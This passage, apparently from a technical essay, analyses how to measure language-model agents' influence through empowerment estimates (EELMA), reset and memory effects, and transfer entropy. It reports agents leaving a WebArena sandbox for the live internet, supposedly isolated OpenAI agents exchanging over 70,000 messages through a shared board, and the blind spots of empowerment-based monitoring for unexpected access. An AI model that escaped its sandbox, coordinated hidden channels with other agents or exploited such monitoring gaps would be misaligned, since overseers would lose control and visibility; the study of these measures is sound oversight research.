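| Every later observation | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Every later observation | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Observations 2 to 10 only | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Observations 2 to 10 only | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| The last observation only | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
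| The last observation only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

At a discount of 0.99, padding ranks the effect that appears at the end far above the one that disappears halfway, and renormalising reverses the order.

Truncating also gives agents that finish quickly a lower score for the same influence. In the Reddit-style forum of WebArena, the successful runs that Song and colleagues recorded averaged 13.6 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.7 for its o3. At a discount of 0.9, a one-bit choice that stays visible throughout the run scores 0.67 bits over 14 steps and 0.78 bits over 20.

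Padding suits a run that ends with a finished product, such as a submitted report. It makes less sense when the harness stops an agent at its token limit halfway through an edit, because the half-edited file then counts as the permanent result.

Renormalising shortens the horizon. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 should increase the average gap from 9 steps to 99, but from the first observation of a 20-step run, the renormalised average only increases from 6.2 to 9.2. Song and colleagues write an infinite sum and don't state how they treat finished runs, so anyone reproducing their values has to check the published code.

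Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid discounting by measuring over a fixed window of $T$ steps. If the interaction ends early, they repeat the final state until the window is full. The repetition doesn't distort their measure, because directed information includes only what each state adds to the states before it, and a repeated state adds nothing. They report bits per window, so a longer window allows a larger value. An agent with four distinguishable choices at every step has 20 bits in a ten-step window and 40 bits in a twenty-step window. Two published values are therefore comparable only if their windows match. The measure also still excludes any effect that appears after the window ends.

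### Why the link to reward needs a world without endings

The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links effective empowerment to average reward states that, for a discount close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma.$$

$\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is effective empowerment, and $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is the average reward over all goals, which is at most 1. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the agent's choices follow its goal. When $\beta$ is near zero, the agent acts almost at random. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

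The proof lets the discount approach 1, which pushes the sampled future state further and further away. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, the distant state no longer depends directly on what the agent does now. It can still carry some information about the action, because both reflect the agent's goal. Someone who wants coffee walks towards the kitchen today and is more likely than other people to be in the kitchen a month from now. The distant state therefore can't reveal more about the action than the goal does:

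$$I(A;S^{+}) \le I(A;R).$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the distant state and $R$ is the reward function that represents the goal. The remaining step is to bound $I(A;R)$ from above. An agent that gains little from choosing well acts almost at random whatever its goal is, so its actions reveal little about the goal.

The argument fails when episodes end because the final state permanently records how the agent got there. Suppose an agent can submit a report or discard it, and either choice ends the run for good. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent picks each option with probability close to one half. The final state reveals the choice, so effective empowerment is close to one bit at long horizons. The theorem's bound would be at most $(0.1/e)^2$ nats, or about 0.002 bits, even if the agent earned the highest possible reward.

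The written condition allows this example because it only requires that the agent can reach every state from its starting state, and the agent can reach both endings. The proof relies on the stronger property that every state stays reachable from wherever the agent goes.

A reset can restore that property. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that a world automatically has that property if it resets to a random state and every state has some chance of being chosen. The Tower of Hanoi runs by Song and colleagues come close, since each starts from one of the 81 arrangements at random. But a coding agent's harness usually restores the same clean copy of a project, so most possible states of the project are never starting points, and the agent may have no way to reach some of them.

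Even a suitable reset can make the bound useless. Song and colleagues draw a new goal for each run of the puzzle. If the analyst treats the next run as a continuation of the last one, actions before the reset have no effect on states after it. As the discount approaches 1, nearly all the weight falls on later runs and average effective empowerment approaches zero, so the bound holds for any agent, however incompetent.

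The theorem also doesn't establish how close to 1 the discount has to be. Song and colleagues use 0.9 when they calculate the maximum for the Tower of Hanoi, and at that value most of the weight falls on the next few moves. The theorem doesn't cover their runs, so their evidence that empowerment tracks capability has to come from the correlations they measured.

### What the reset leaves behind

After a reset, an analyst can divide the state into the part that the harness restored, $W'$, and the part that it left alone, $M'$. The restored part is the same whatever the agent did, so it carries no information about the agent's actions:

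$$I(A; W', M' \mid s) = I(A; M' \mid s).$$

If the analyst defines the state as the sandbox and the harness wipes the whole sandbox, there is no $M'$, and any agent's influence beyond the episode is zero by definition. If the state also includes memory files, shared code repositories or sent messages, an agent's influence can last beyond the episode.

Suppose two agents each choose one of 16 drafts at the start of a 20-step run. The file agent saves its draft in the sandbox. The email agent sends its draft to a supplier, and the sandbox keeps a copy in the sent folder. Both drafts remain readable in the sandbox until the run ends, so each choice is worth four bits at every later step. At a discount of 0.9, both agents get 3.1 bits with truncating, 3.6 with padding and 3.5 with renormalising. The harness then deletes the sandbox, but the supplier still has the email.

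| When the analyst reads the outcome | What the state includes | File agent (bits) | Email agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute before the reset | Sandbox | 4 | 4 |
| One day after the reset | Sandbox | 0 | 0 |
| One day after the reset | Sandbox and supplier's inbox | 0 | 4 |

None of the three treatments can distinguish the agents, because each uses only what happened during the run. Padding is especially misleading for the file agent, since it treats a deleted file as permanent. A horizon measured in tool calls does not reach the last row of the table, because the agent makes no calls after its run ends. Clock time continues after the run, so hours or days are a better unit for an overseer who wants to know what an agent leaves behind. The overseer also needs a record of the places outside the sandbox, and measuring influence over them is a separate problem.

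Defining the state as the sandbox is reasonable if the reset restores everything the agent can touch, but agents sometimes leave the sandbox. Song and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2.5-32B left WebArena's copy of Reddit for outside addresses in 43 of 106 runs. It visited the real Reddit site 130 times. Most of these visits probably change little, but a comment posted there would survive the reset.

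### Memory between runs

Many harnesses deliberately carry information from one run to the next by saving notes to a memory file and adding some of them to the next prompt. A small amount of memory can make a large difference to what an agent can reach. Song and colleagues found this within single runs when they removed the automatic login from a WebArena shop, so the agent had to find the password on one page and type it on another. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. If an agent writes the password to a memory file, it can log in on its next run without searching for the password again.

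A memory file that survives resets also makes repeated trials harder to compare. Averaging over 50 runs assumes that they all began in the same state, but the fiftieth run begins with whatever the previous 49 saved, so the agent's empowerment at the start may differ each time. Deleting the file before each run solves this problem, but the agent being measured may then be one that nobody uses.

A file that survives a reset doesn't necessarily influence the next run. Suppose an agent can save any one of 16 notes, which gives it four bits of empowerment over the file. If the harness summarises the note as either "urgent" or "not urgent" before adding it to the next prompt, at most one bit reaches the next run. If the harness never loads the file, the next run receives no information from it, although the agent still has four bits of empowerment over the file.

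Hafez and colleagues cite recent work in which agents lost track of constraints after the harness compressed their history, and in which performance declined as memory ran for a long time. Their own data couldn't show such losses because the conversation logs recorded each message once and used that record as both what one side sent and what the other received. They conclude that detecting a dropped or altered message requires two separate records, one at each end. For a memory file, that means logging both what one run saves and what the next run gets in its prompt.

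Long-running harnesses postpone the reset. Hafez and colleagues include conversations between a person and a language model that last up to 1,402 paired turns, though all of them come from one author. At a discount of 0.99, less than a millionth of the weight from the first turn of such a conversation falls after the end, so how we treat finished runs hardly matters there. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight human hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which gives companies a reason to let runs go on longer. In a long run, though, the harness may have to compress or discard old text. The boundary that matters for the agent's influence is then the point where the harness drops information, which can come well before the run ends.

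Separate runs can also become connected unintentionally. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared board. A message on such a board can outlast the run that produced it and become part of another agent's prompt. If an analyst resets each agent's sandbox but not the board, an empowerment value calculated one episode at a time omits the agents' influence on each other's runs.

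## Estimating empowerment from transcripts

An analyst who has only an agent's transcripts can't send the agent back to an earlier page to try something else. Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to estimate effective empowerment from recorded text alone. It needs no list of states or transition probabilities, so it can produce an estimate for an agent on almost any website. But the estimate still depends on a choice of actions, state and horizon, and some of these choices are made inside a neural network, where they are hard to inspect.

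### How EELMA works

EELMA first collects triples from many recorded runs. Each triple contains an observation $o$, the agent's next action $a$, and a later observation $o_*$ from a random number of steps ahead. A pretrained text encoder converts each of the three into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network then compresses each list to 32 numbers.

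The next stage is a matching test. The estimator receives 256 triples at a time and has to match each starting observation to its own later observation, with the other 255 later observations as decoys. It does this once with only the starting observation and once with the action as well. If adding the action makes the matching easier, the action carries information about the future.

Training raises the scores of true pairs and lowers the scores of decoys. The scores then approximate two log ratios:

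$$f(o,a,o_*) \approx \log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)} + c_1(o,a),$$

$$g(o,o_*) \approx \log\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)} + c_2(o).$$

$P(o_*)$ is how often the later observation occurs across all the runs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are leftover terms that training does not control. EELMA subtracts $g$ from $f$, which cancels $P(o_*)$, and averages the result over all the triples. If the leftover terms cancel too, the average is the effective empowerment.

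For example, suppose an agent approves half of its refund requests, and an approval always leads to a confirmation page. That page makes up 1% of the later observations in the recorded runs. Given the request and the approval, the score is $\log_2(1/0.01) = 6.64$ bits. Given only the request, it is $\log_2(0.5/0.01) = 5.64$ bits. The difference is one bit, which is the right value for a choice between two equally likely outcomes.

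| Input | EELMA's choice |
|---|---|
| Actions | Each game move, browser command or tool call |
| State | The text of an observation, compressed to 32 numbers |
| Transition probabilities | Only the two ratios above, learned from what the agent did in the recorded runs |
| Horizon | A random number of steps, with short gaps more likely than long ones |
| Starting state | An average over the observations the agent reached |

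The choice of state is the hardest to check. EELMA defines empowerment over the hidden states of the environment, but the trained encoder determines which texts count as the same state. Nobody can look up whether it treats the confirmations for orders 1041 and 1042 as one outcome or two. Training also favours any detail that helps with the matching, even if the agent didn't influence it. For example, if every page shows a clock, the time on the current page may be enough to pick out the right later page from 256 candidates, because the decoys come from other runs. The estimator could then match pages correctly without learning anything about the effect of the action.

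Learning from recorded behaviour also brings back the problem of common causes. Suppose an agent has to visit one of 16 pages and writes the page's name in a private note before opening it. The note predicts the page perfectly, so writing it can score up to four bits, even though the agent would have opened the same page without the note.

### Checking EELMA against games with known states

Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct counting in two text games in which a program tracks the true state. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with boxes. In one version immovable boxes enclose the agent, in another they leave an open route, and in the third the agent can push the boxes. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the other game, a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 800 runs.

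EELMA and direct counting ranked the states similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Both gave low values to an agent trapped by immovable boxes and higher values to one that could push its way out. This is good evidence that EELMA works in small games where the agent keeps returning to the same states. The direct counts aren't a perfect reference, because they also come from recorded runs, and counting overestimates influence in states the agent rarely visited.

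In the harder paraphrase test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded every observation, so many different sentences described the same arrangement of disks. Direct counting should fail here because it treats each new sentence as a new state. The table gives the average empowerment from each method, in bits.

| Game | Counting, original text | EELMA, original text | Counting, paraphrases | EELMA, paraphrases |
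|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, paraphrasing barely changed the EELMA estimate, while the counting estimate collapsed. But the paraphrasing prompt required the model to keep the coordinates unchanged, so the digits still identified the state. In the Tower of Hanoi, the paraphrases replaced numbers with phrases such as "the third ring", and the EELMA estimate fell to less than a tenth of the value obtained by counting on the original text.

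In the main text, Song and colleagues nevertheless present the method as robust in both games. They report a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits for paraphrased Tower of Hanoi states, lower than the 0.158 bits for the original text. But the averages in the table differ by 0.27 bits, and a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error if both use the same weights for the states. The two results must therefore come from different runs or different ways of averaging over states. The paper's appendix describes EELMA as only partly handling the variation in wording.

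The choice of encoder also affected the results. On paraphrased Gridworld text, the typical error ranged from 0.034 bits with the smallest of three encoders to 0.054 bits with a mid-sized one. Lightly adapting the encoder during training halved the error compared with leaving it unchanged, but retraining all of it or just its last two layers made training collapse.

As an alternative, Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and a summary of the recorded moves, and asked it to score each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, but the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, so comparing them with values in bits doesn't show much about the model's judgement.

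They also used the games to test whether empowerment follows skill. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment in both games (see the discussion of hidden reasoning). Across this and other changes, such as longer memory or a different model, empowerment and average reward tended to rise and fall together. The reward matters for interpreting the result because an agent that doesn't reason may simply repeat the same move more often, which lowers mutual information even if the agent has lost no control.

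Among the openly available models, empowerment increased with size for Qwen2.5 but not clearly for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. In harder versions of the games, which had more boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the channel capacity, and their rewards also fell.

### Web browsing and customer service

Nobody has a usable list of a website's true states, so Song and colleagues could no longer compare EELMA with direct counts. Instead, they tested whether its estimates tracked task performance, using agents based on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four WebArena sites. All four models were older ones by October 2026, and the three from OpenAI solved only 5% to 17% of the tasks on each site.

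The performance measure was discounted reward, which is higher when an agent succeeds in fewer steps. Its rank correlation with estimated empowerment was 0.39 over the 16 combinations of model and site. If the two were unrelated and the points independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear about one time in seven. The points aren't independent, because each model and each site appears in four of them.

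Within three of the sites, Song and colleagues report much higher correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. They call these rank correlations, but the values match the ordinary linear correlations between the published averages for the three OpenAI models. If the figures were calculated that way, each one uses only three data points and leaves out Qwen. With the same published averages, the correlations are quite different when success rate replaces discounted reward.

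| Site | Correlation of empowerment with discounted reward | Correlation of empowerment with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit-style forum | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Three points are too few for any of these numbers to be reliable. The gap between the columns comes mostly from o3. On the forum, o3 solved the largest share of tasks, 18 of 105, compared with 15 of 106 for GPT-4o. But it took more steps and had the lowest empowerment of the three, 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. Whether empowerment tracks capability therefore depends on how much capability includes speed.

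On the other benchmark, τ-bench, Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on airline and retail customer service tasks. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.71, but with only six points, a correlation this strong would again occur by chance about one time in seven. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, in the same order as reward. In retail, the order went the wrong way. Much of the pooled correlation probably comes from the difference between the two domains, since agents passed 28% to 34% of the airline tasks and only 3% to 7% of the retail ones.

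Simpler measures correlated less well with reward than EELMA did on WebArena. The best of them, the variety of pages an agent visited, had a correlation of 0.16. On τ-bench its correlation was −0.71, because weaker models produced more varied behaviour. The share of an agent's states that were unique had a correlation of 0.60 on τ-bench, close to EELMA's 0.71, but −0.38 on WebArena. EELMA was the only measure with a clearly positive correlation on both benchmarks, which is the best argument for it in these data.

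In the conference's plain-language summary, Song and colleagues write that empowerment "reliably predicts" how well agents perform in web browsing and customer service. The correlations, 0.39 over 16 points and 0.71 over six, are too weak to support that claim.

### High scores without success

In the retail domain of τ-bench, smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages. If the analyst measured outcomes in the shop's order records instead of the agent's observations, these calls would add nothing to the score.

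Qwen2.5-32B had a similar mismatch on the forum, where it performed poorly but had estimated empowerment close to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In about 40% of its runs, it left for outside sites and found a wide variety of pages, which Song and colleagues say artificially inflated the estimate. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to predict task success, but an overseer might consider the higher estimate accurate because an agent that reaches the live internet has more places to act. EELMA can't distinguish these interpretations because it doesn't account for whether the agent was supposed to visit outside sites.

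On the shopping site, reward did not rise or fall with empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that agents could find the right pages but still answer wrongly because they reasoned poorly about prices. That is plausible, but the agents also differed little in performance. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment, 0.69 bits, and solved 24 of 187 tasks, while GPT-4o-mini had 0.50 bits and solved 29, a five-task difference that could easily be chance.

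### The login case

EELMA also scores each individual action. Song and colleagues proposed using these scores to detect when an agent gains access that its overseers did not expect. The idea goes back to the project's original proposal, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The proposal aimed to measure the power of language-model agents, and predicted that an agent that gained elevated system privileges would show higher empowerment even if nobody had labelled privileges as a concern.

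In a test on the WebArena shop without automatic login, GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits per run, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones (p < 0.001). Valid passwords scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112 bits. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.32), since the agent typed an invalid username only 22 times.

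The scores separated valid logins from failed ones without anyone telling the estimator what a login was, which is useful for monitoring. It is less clear that they measure power. For an action $a$ taken at observation $o$, the exact score is

$$\sum_{o_*} P(o_*\mid o,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*\mid o)},$$

which measures how different the future after this action is from the average future after that observation. It can never be negative, and it doesn't distinguish gaining access from losing it. Suppose half of the typed passwords are valid and lead to the admin panel, and the other half leave the agent locked out for the rest of the run. Both kinds of future are equally different from the average, so the valid and invalid passwords should each score one bit. The large gap that EELMA found therefore isn't something the definition predicts in general, and the negative values must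 be estimation errors.

The score also depends on how often the action occurs in the recorded runs. If one run in 100 logs in and the rest fail, a successful login can score up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If every run logs in straight away with the same password, the score is zero, because the future after the login is then the same as the average future. An overseer looking for high scores would therefore miss an agent that always takes control of the admin panel. To test the prediction in the MATS proposal directly, an analyst would have to compare the agent's empowerment on pages before and after the login, instead of scoring the typing.

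### Why the estimate can be too high, too low or negative

The conditional mutual information that EELMA targets is a difference between two larger quantities:

$$I(A;O_*\mid O) = I(O,A;O_*) - I(O;O_*).$$

The matching tests give a lower bound on each term on the right. This kind of bound is called contrastive because it compares a true pair with decoys. For a score $f$ and $K$ candidates, of which $y_1$ is the true one, it is

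$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_k)}}\right].$$

The true candidate is one of the $K$ terms averaged in the denominator, so the fraction can never exceed $K$ and the bound can never exceed $\log K$. With EELMA's 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows, in simulations where the true mutual information is known, that the estimate stays flat once the true value passes this limit, so the error grows as the true value does.

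Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound. If the true values are 6 bits with the action and 3 without it, and the bounds are 5.5 and 2, the difference is 3.5 bits, which overstates the true 3. If the true values are 12 and 11 bits but both bounds stop at 8, the difference is zero, although the action contributes one bit. The difference can even be negative if training works better without the action than with it.

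EELMA's estimate has an even weaker guarantee, because it subtracts the raw scores $f$ and $g$ instead of the two bounds. Adding 1 to all 256 scores for one starting observation and action multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. Training therefore doesn't favor either version, but the estimate for that action rises by 1.44 bits. The leftover terms $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from this freedom to shift the scores.

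Song and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may not cancel with a limited number of decoys, but say that they vanish as the number grows. The loss doesn't force them to vanish, because the shift cancels in the loss however many decoys there are. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the best possible score that includes an arbitrary term of this kind. The agreement with direct counting suggests that the leftover terms stayed small in the games. On the web, there is no independent value to check them against.

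Sordoni and colleagues also show how to get a lower bound on conditional information, which requires drawing the decoys from the same starting condition as the true candidate. For the refund agent, this means comparing the page that followed an approval with pages that followed the same request under other choices. The clock on the page would then no longer help identify the true candidate, since every candidate would share the same starting time. Sordoni and colleagues call the lack of such samples one of the biggest hurdles, and for a live website an analyst usually has only one observed outcome for each page.

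One workaround is to have a language model generate the decoys by writing pages that might plausibly have followed the request. The analyst then has to subtract a penalty from the bound for how far the model's pages differ from the real distribution. That penalty can't be measured accurately without many real futures from the same start.

Other estimators avoid the $\log K$ ceiling but are less stable. One family uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which includes an average of exponentials that a few rare samples can dominate. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators violate basic rules, such as the rule that processing data can't add information. With such an estimator, removing detail from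 the recorded outcomes could by itself raise an agent's measured empowerment, even though it can't raise the true value.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies the contrastive method so that, with many samples, it behaves like the Donsker–Varadhan bound or a looser alternative, depending on a setting. Such estimators are difficult to evaluate on text. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) points out that researchers had tested them mostly on Gaussian data, where the true mutual information is easy to calculate.

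### What a limited number of samples can certify

A better estimator would still face a limit that applies to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns $N$ independent samples into a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time whatever the true distribution is. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, such a procedure will report no more than

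$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

at least 96% of the time. A nat is about 1.44 bits. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and a million at most about 47.

Large sets of possibilities look alike in small samples. Suppose an analyst records 1,000 messages that an agent saved to a file, and all of them are different. The agent might be choosing from $10^{5000}$ messages or from a fixed pool of ten million, because 1,000 random picks from the smaller pool will all be different 95% of the time. A choice from that pool carries at most 23.3 bits, so an analyst who wants to be right in both cases can't claim more than that from the samples.

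The limit barely matters for the values EELMA reports, which are all below one bit, but it matters a great deal for capacity. Writing a 1,000-token message to a file gives an agent up to about 16,600 bits, and certifying that much would take around $10^{2500}$ samples. The samples also have to be independent, and successive steps of one run aren't, so a log with a million steps may be equivalent to far fewer independent samples.

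The theorem doesn't apply if the analyst knows something about the channel in advance. Someone who knows that a disk returns exactly what the agent wrote can calculate its capacity without any samples. In a game with 81 states, no action can carry more than about 6.3 bits about the next state, and an analyst can estimate every transition by repeated trials. An agent on the open internet has neither known software nor a short list of states.

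McAllester and Stratos also suggest giving up the guarantee and instead estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. For an agent, one language model could predict the later page from the current page alone, and another from the current page and the action. The difference between their average log losses would estimate the effect of the action. Each model's loss overestimates the entropy if its predictions are imperfect, so the difference can be too high or too low.

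This approach outperformed lower-bound methods in synthetic tests with large amounts of information. But if a later web page has 900 bits of entropy and the action accounts for one of them, a 1% error in one of the two models is nine times as large as the effect.

### Whether correlation is enough

Song and colleagues use effective empowerment as a proxy for general capability and don't claim that EELMA measures an agent's channel capacity. A proxy only has to rise and fall with capability, so a constant error or a factor of two in the estimates would do no harm as long as more capable agents still scored higher. On this view, most of the statistical problems are tolerable. For example, the negative values for invalid passwords are wrong as amounts of information, but they can still rank actions correctly.

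Song and colleagues report that training the estimator for WebArena added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs, and that the estimates stabilized after about half of the data. Benchmarks need people to write tasks and check answers, whereas EELMA doesn't use goals or rewards. It could also detect abilities that no benchmark tests for. They recommend it as a complement to task scores, especially where no rewards are available.

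The argument depends on errors being similar for all the agents compared, but in the failure cases they differed. Invalid tool calls raised the scores of the weaker models most, and visits to outside websites raised one model's score more than the others'. These differences changed the ranking, which a constant error would not have done. An evaluator can detect such cases by checking the scores against rewards, but rewards aren't available in the settings where the proxy would be most useful.

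Empowerment estimates still depend on the agents' goals, even though the formula doesn't include them. The WebArena agents were pursuing tasks, and a language model wrote extra ones to provide enough runs. A different mix of tasks would have led the agents to different pages and changed their estimated empowerment. The method therefore mainly saves the work of checking answers, since someone or something still has to supply the tasks.

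The theory gives limited support because the theorem linking effective empowerment to reward assumes that every state stays reachable, which isn't true of most office software. Even a strong correlation would justify only ranking agents on the same tasks, not estimating what an agent could do if it behaved differently.

### Estimating the maximum from recorded data

An estimator of the maximum would have to consider behaviour that the agent never showed. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, attempt this for simulated robots and mazes. Their method is offline, meaning that it learns only from existing recordings. They define empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between a randomly chosen skill and a later state, where a skill is one of 50 numbered ways of behaving. This version of empowerment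 can't exceed $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits.

The method learns how likely each skill is to reach each later state. It does this recursively, because the chance of reaching a state from here depends on the chance of reaching it from the next state. The recordings therefore only have to contain the individual steps. If one run goes from the entrance to a junction and another goes from the junction to the exit, the method can evaluate a skill that goes from the entrance to the exit, even if no run did. It then adjusts the skills to make their destinations easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying too far from recorded actions.

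Garg and colleagues checked the results by eye, because nobody can calculate the true maximum in these environments. The estimates were highest at the junctions of a maze and low in its dead ends. In another maze, they fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. A simulated ant's estimated empowerment rose as it approached a ball and dropped when it kicked the ball away. We would expect these patterns, but they don't show that the values are accurate in bits.

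They also compared their method with four earlier approaches, including an adaptation of EELMA that subtracts two contrastive scores. This adaptation captured only coarse trends and produced noisy maps. An estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave almost unlimited values, and one based on skills reached its ceiling nearly everywhere. The EELMA adaptation used a different loss on robot data, so its poor performance is only weak evidence against EELMA's results on text.

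The penalty's weight strongly affects the estimate. On recordings where the ant mostly dribbled the ball, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 changed empowerment around the ball from a peak to a low point, because every skill ended up dribbling. If the penalty were too small, the skills would rely on actions that the recordings don't cover, and the analyst would have no evidence of what those actions do.

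Suppose a language-model agent has always read customer records and never deleted one. A strong penalty for departing from past behavior keeps every skill close to reading, so the estimate leaves out deletion. A weak penalty lets a skill call the delete tool, but the estimated effect of that call is then a guess. Garg and colleagues also add small amounts of noise to the actions, which makes sense for a robot's movements but not for the text of a tool call.

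## Applying transfer entropy to text

Transfer entropy measures how much one recorded series helps to predict another. Unlike empowerment, it needs no list of possible actions and no maximisation, so it looks easier to apply to a language-model agent. The agent's calls and the results that come back seem to form two such series in a transcript, but they rarely run side by side for thousands of readings, as Schreiber's heartbeat and breathing signals do.

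### What the calculation needs

The two series need a common clock, so that the analyst knows which values came first. The analyst also chooses how far back to look in each series, and this choice can reverse which one appears to have the stronger influence. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2022), in *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult*, compared almost 800 monthly measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Temperature appeared to influence carbon dioxide more than the reverse when they looked back less than four months, but carbon dioxide appeared to be the stronger influence when they looked back more than six months.

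Longer histories also need more data. With two kinds of event and one step of history in each series, the calculation uses the frequencies of 8 combinations. With eight kinds of event and three steps of history in each series, there are $8^7$ combinations, or about 2.1 million.

To estimate those frequencies from one recording, the analyst treats every step as another sample of the same process, so the statistics must stay stable over time. Suppose two agents that can't see each other each write "read" or "edit" at every step. In the first half of the day both write "read" 90% of the time, and in the second half both write "edit" 90% of the time. An analyst who pools the whole day and looks back one step finds a transfer entropy of 0.09 bits per step in each direction. Neither agent influences the other, but each one's last word is evidence of which half of the day it is, and so helps predict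 the other's next word.

### Where transcripts fall short

The first difficulty is choosing a time step. If one step is one call and its result, a ten-token command and a 2,000-token edit count equally. If one step is one token, the two series never overlap, because the model and the tool take turns producing output.

Runs are also short. Song and colleagues' successful forum runs averaged 14 to 20 steps, depending on the model, barely enough to fill the smallest table of 8 combinations. Hafez and colleagues had this problem with a one-step measure that has the form of a normalised transfer entropy. They sorted messages into coarse categories and measured how much each message reduced the uncertainty about the reply. In 58 conversations between a person and a language model, the effect of the model's messages was distinguishable from chance in only 25, and the effect of the person's messages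 in 36. They treat the remaining conversations as inconclusive, because a real effect can go undetected in a short record.

The statistics drift during a conversation too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when two language models talk to each other, their vocabulary becomes steadily less varied and consecutive turns share more wording. A coding agent changes more obviously, since it mostly reads files at the beginning and edits them later.

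The hardest problem is that a tool's results are mostly replies to the agent's own calls. A heart keeps beating whatever the lungs do, so its past is a meaningful baseline for measuring their influence. A file-reading tool returns nothing until the agent calls it, and its last result usually gives little clue to its next one. Transfer entropy then mostly measures how much the calls reveal about the results. An agent that reads one of eight familiar files at random scores three bits per step, although it changes nothing, while an agent that sets a customer's account to one of eight statuses scores zero if the tool always returns "ok".

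### Many runs in place of one long series

An analyst with 1,000 runs can estimate each step separately, treating the runs as 1,000 samples of step five, another 1,000 of step six, and so on. The statistics then don't need to be stable within a run, but the runs must be alike in other ways. If half of them come from a task that calls for reading and half from one that calls for editing, the task creates the same 0.09 bits of spurious influence as the time of day did in the earlier example. The samples for later steps are also biased, because they include only runs that haven't finished.

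Hafez and colleagues pooled eight 25-turn conversations between language models into 184 observations and found an effect distinguishable from chance in both directions. When they replaced each message with one from another turn and left the surrounding messages alone, the typical score fell by 87% to 92% across their tests, depending on how they chose the replacements. The score therefore depends on which message came before which reply. They still describe the score as observational, because swapping entries in a log doesn't show what the other side would have written after a different message.

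### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, avoid counting altogether. Their estimator is a language model, whose token probabilities take the place of the counts. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, gives the influence of a speaker $Y$ on the next message of a speaker $X$:

$$\mathrm{STE}_{Y\to X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X\mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-) - \log p(X\mid X^-,Z^-)\big].$$

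$X^-$ and $Y^-$ are the two speakers' earlier messages, and $Z^-$ is everything that anyone else has written. The calculation has four steps:

1. The estimator reads the whole conversation, and the analyst adds up the log probabilities it gives to the tokens that $X$ actually wrote.
2. The analyst blocks the estimator's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens, from $X$'s new message to $Y$'s recent messages. The text and all other links stay in place.
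3. The analyst adds up the log probabilities again, subtracts the new total from the first and divides by the number of tokens, which gives bits per token.
4. The analyst averages the result over all of $X$'s messages that follow a recent message from $Y$.

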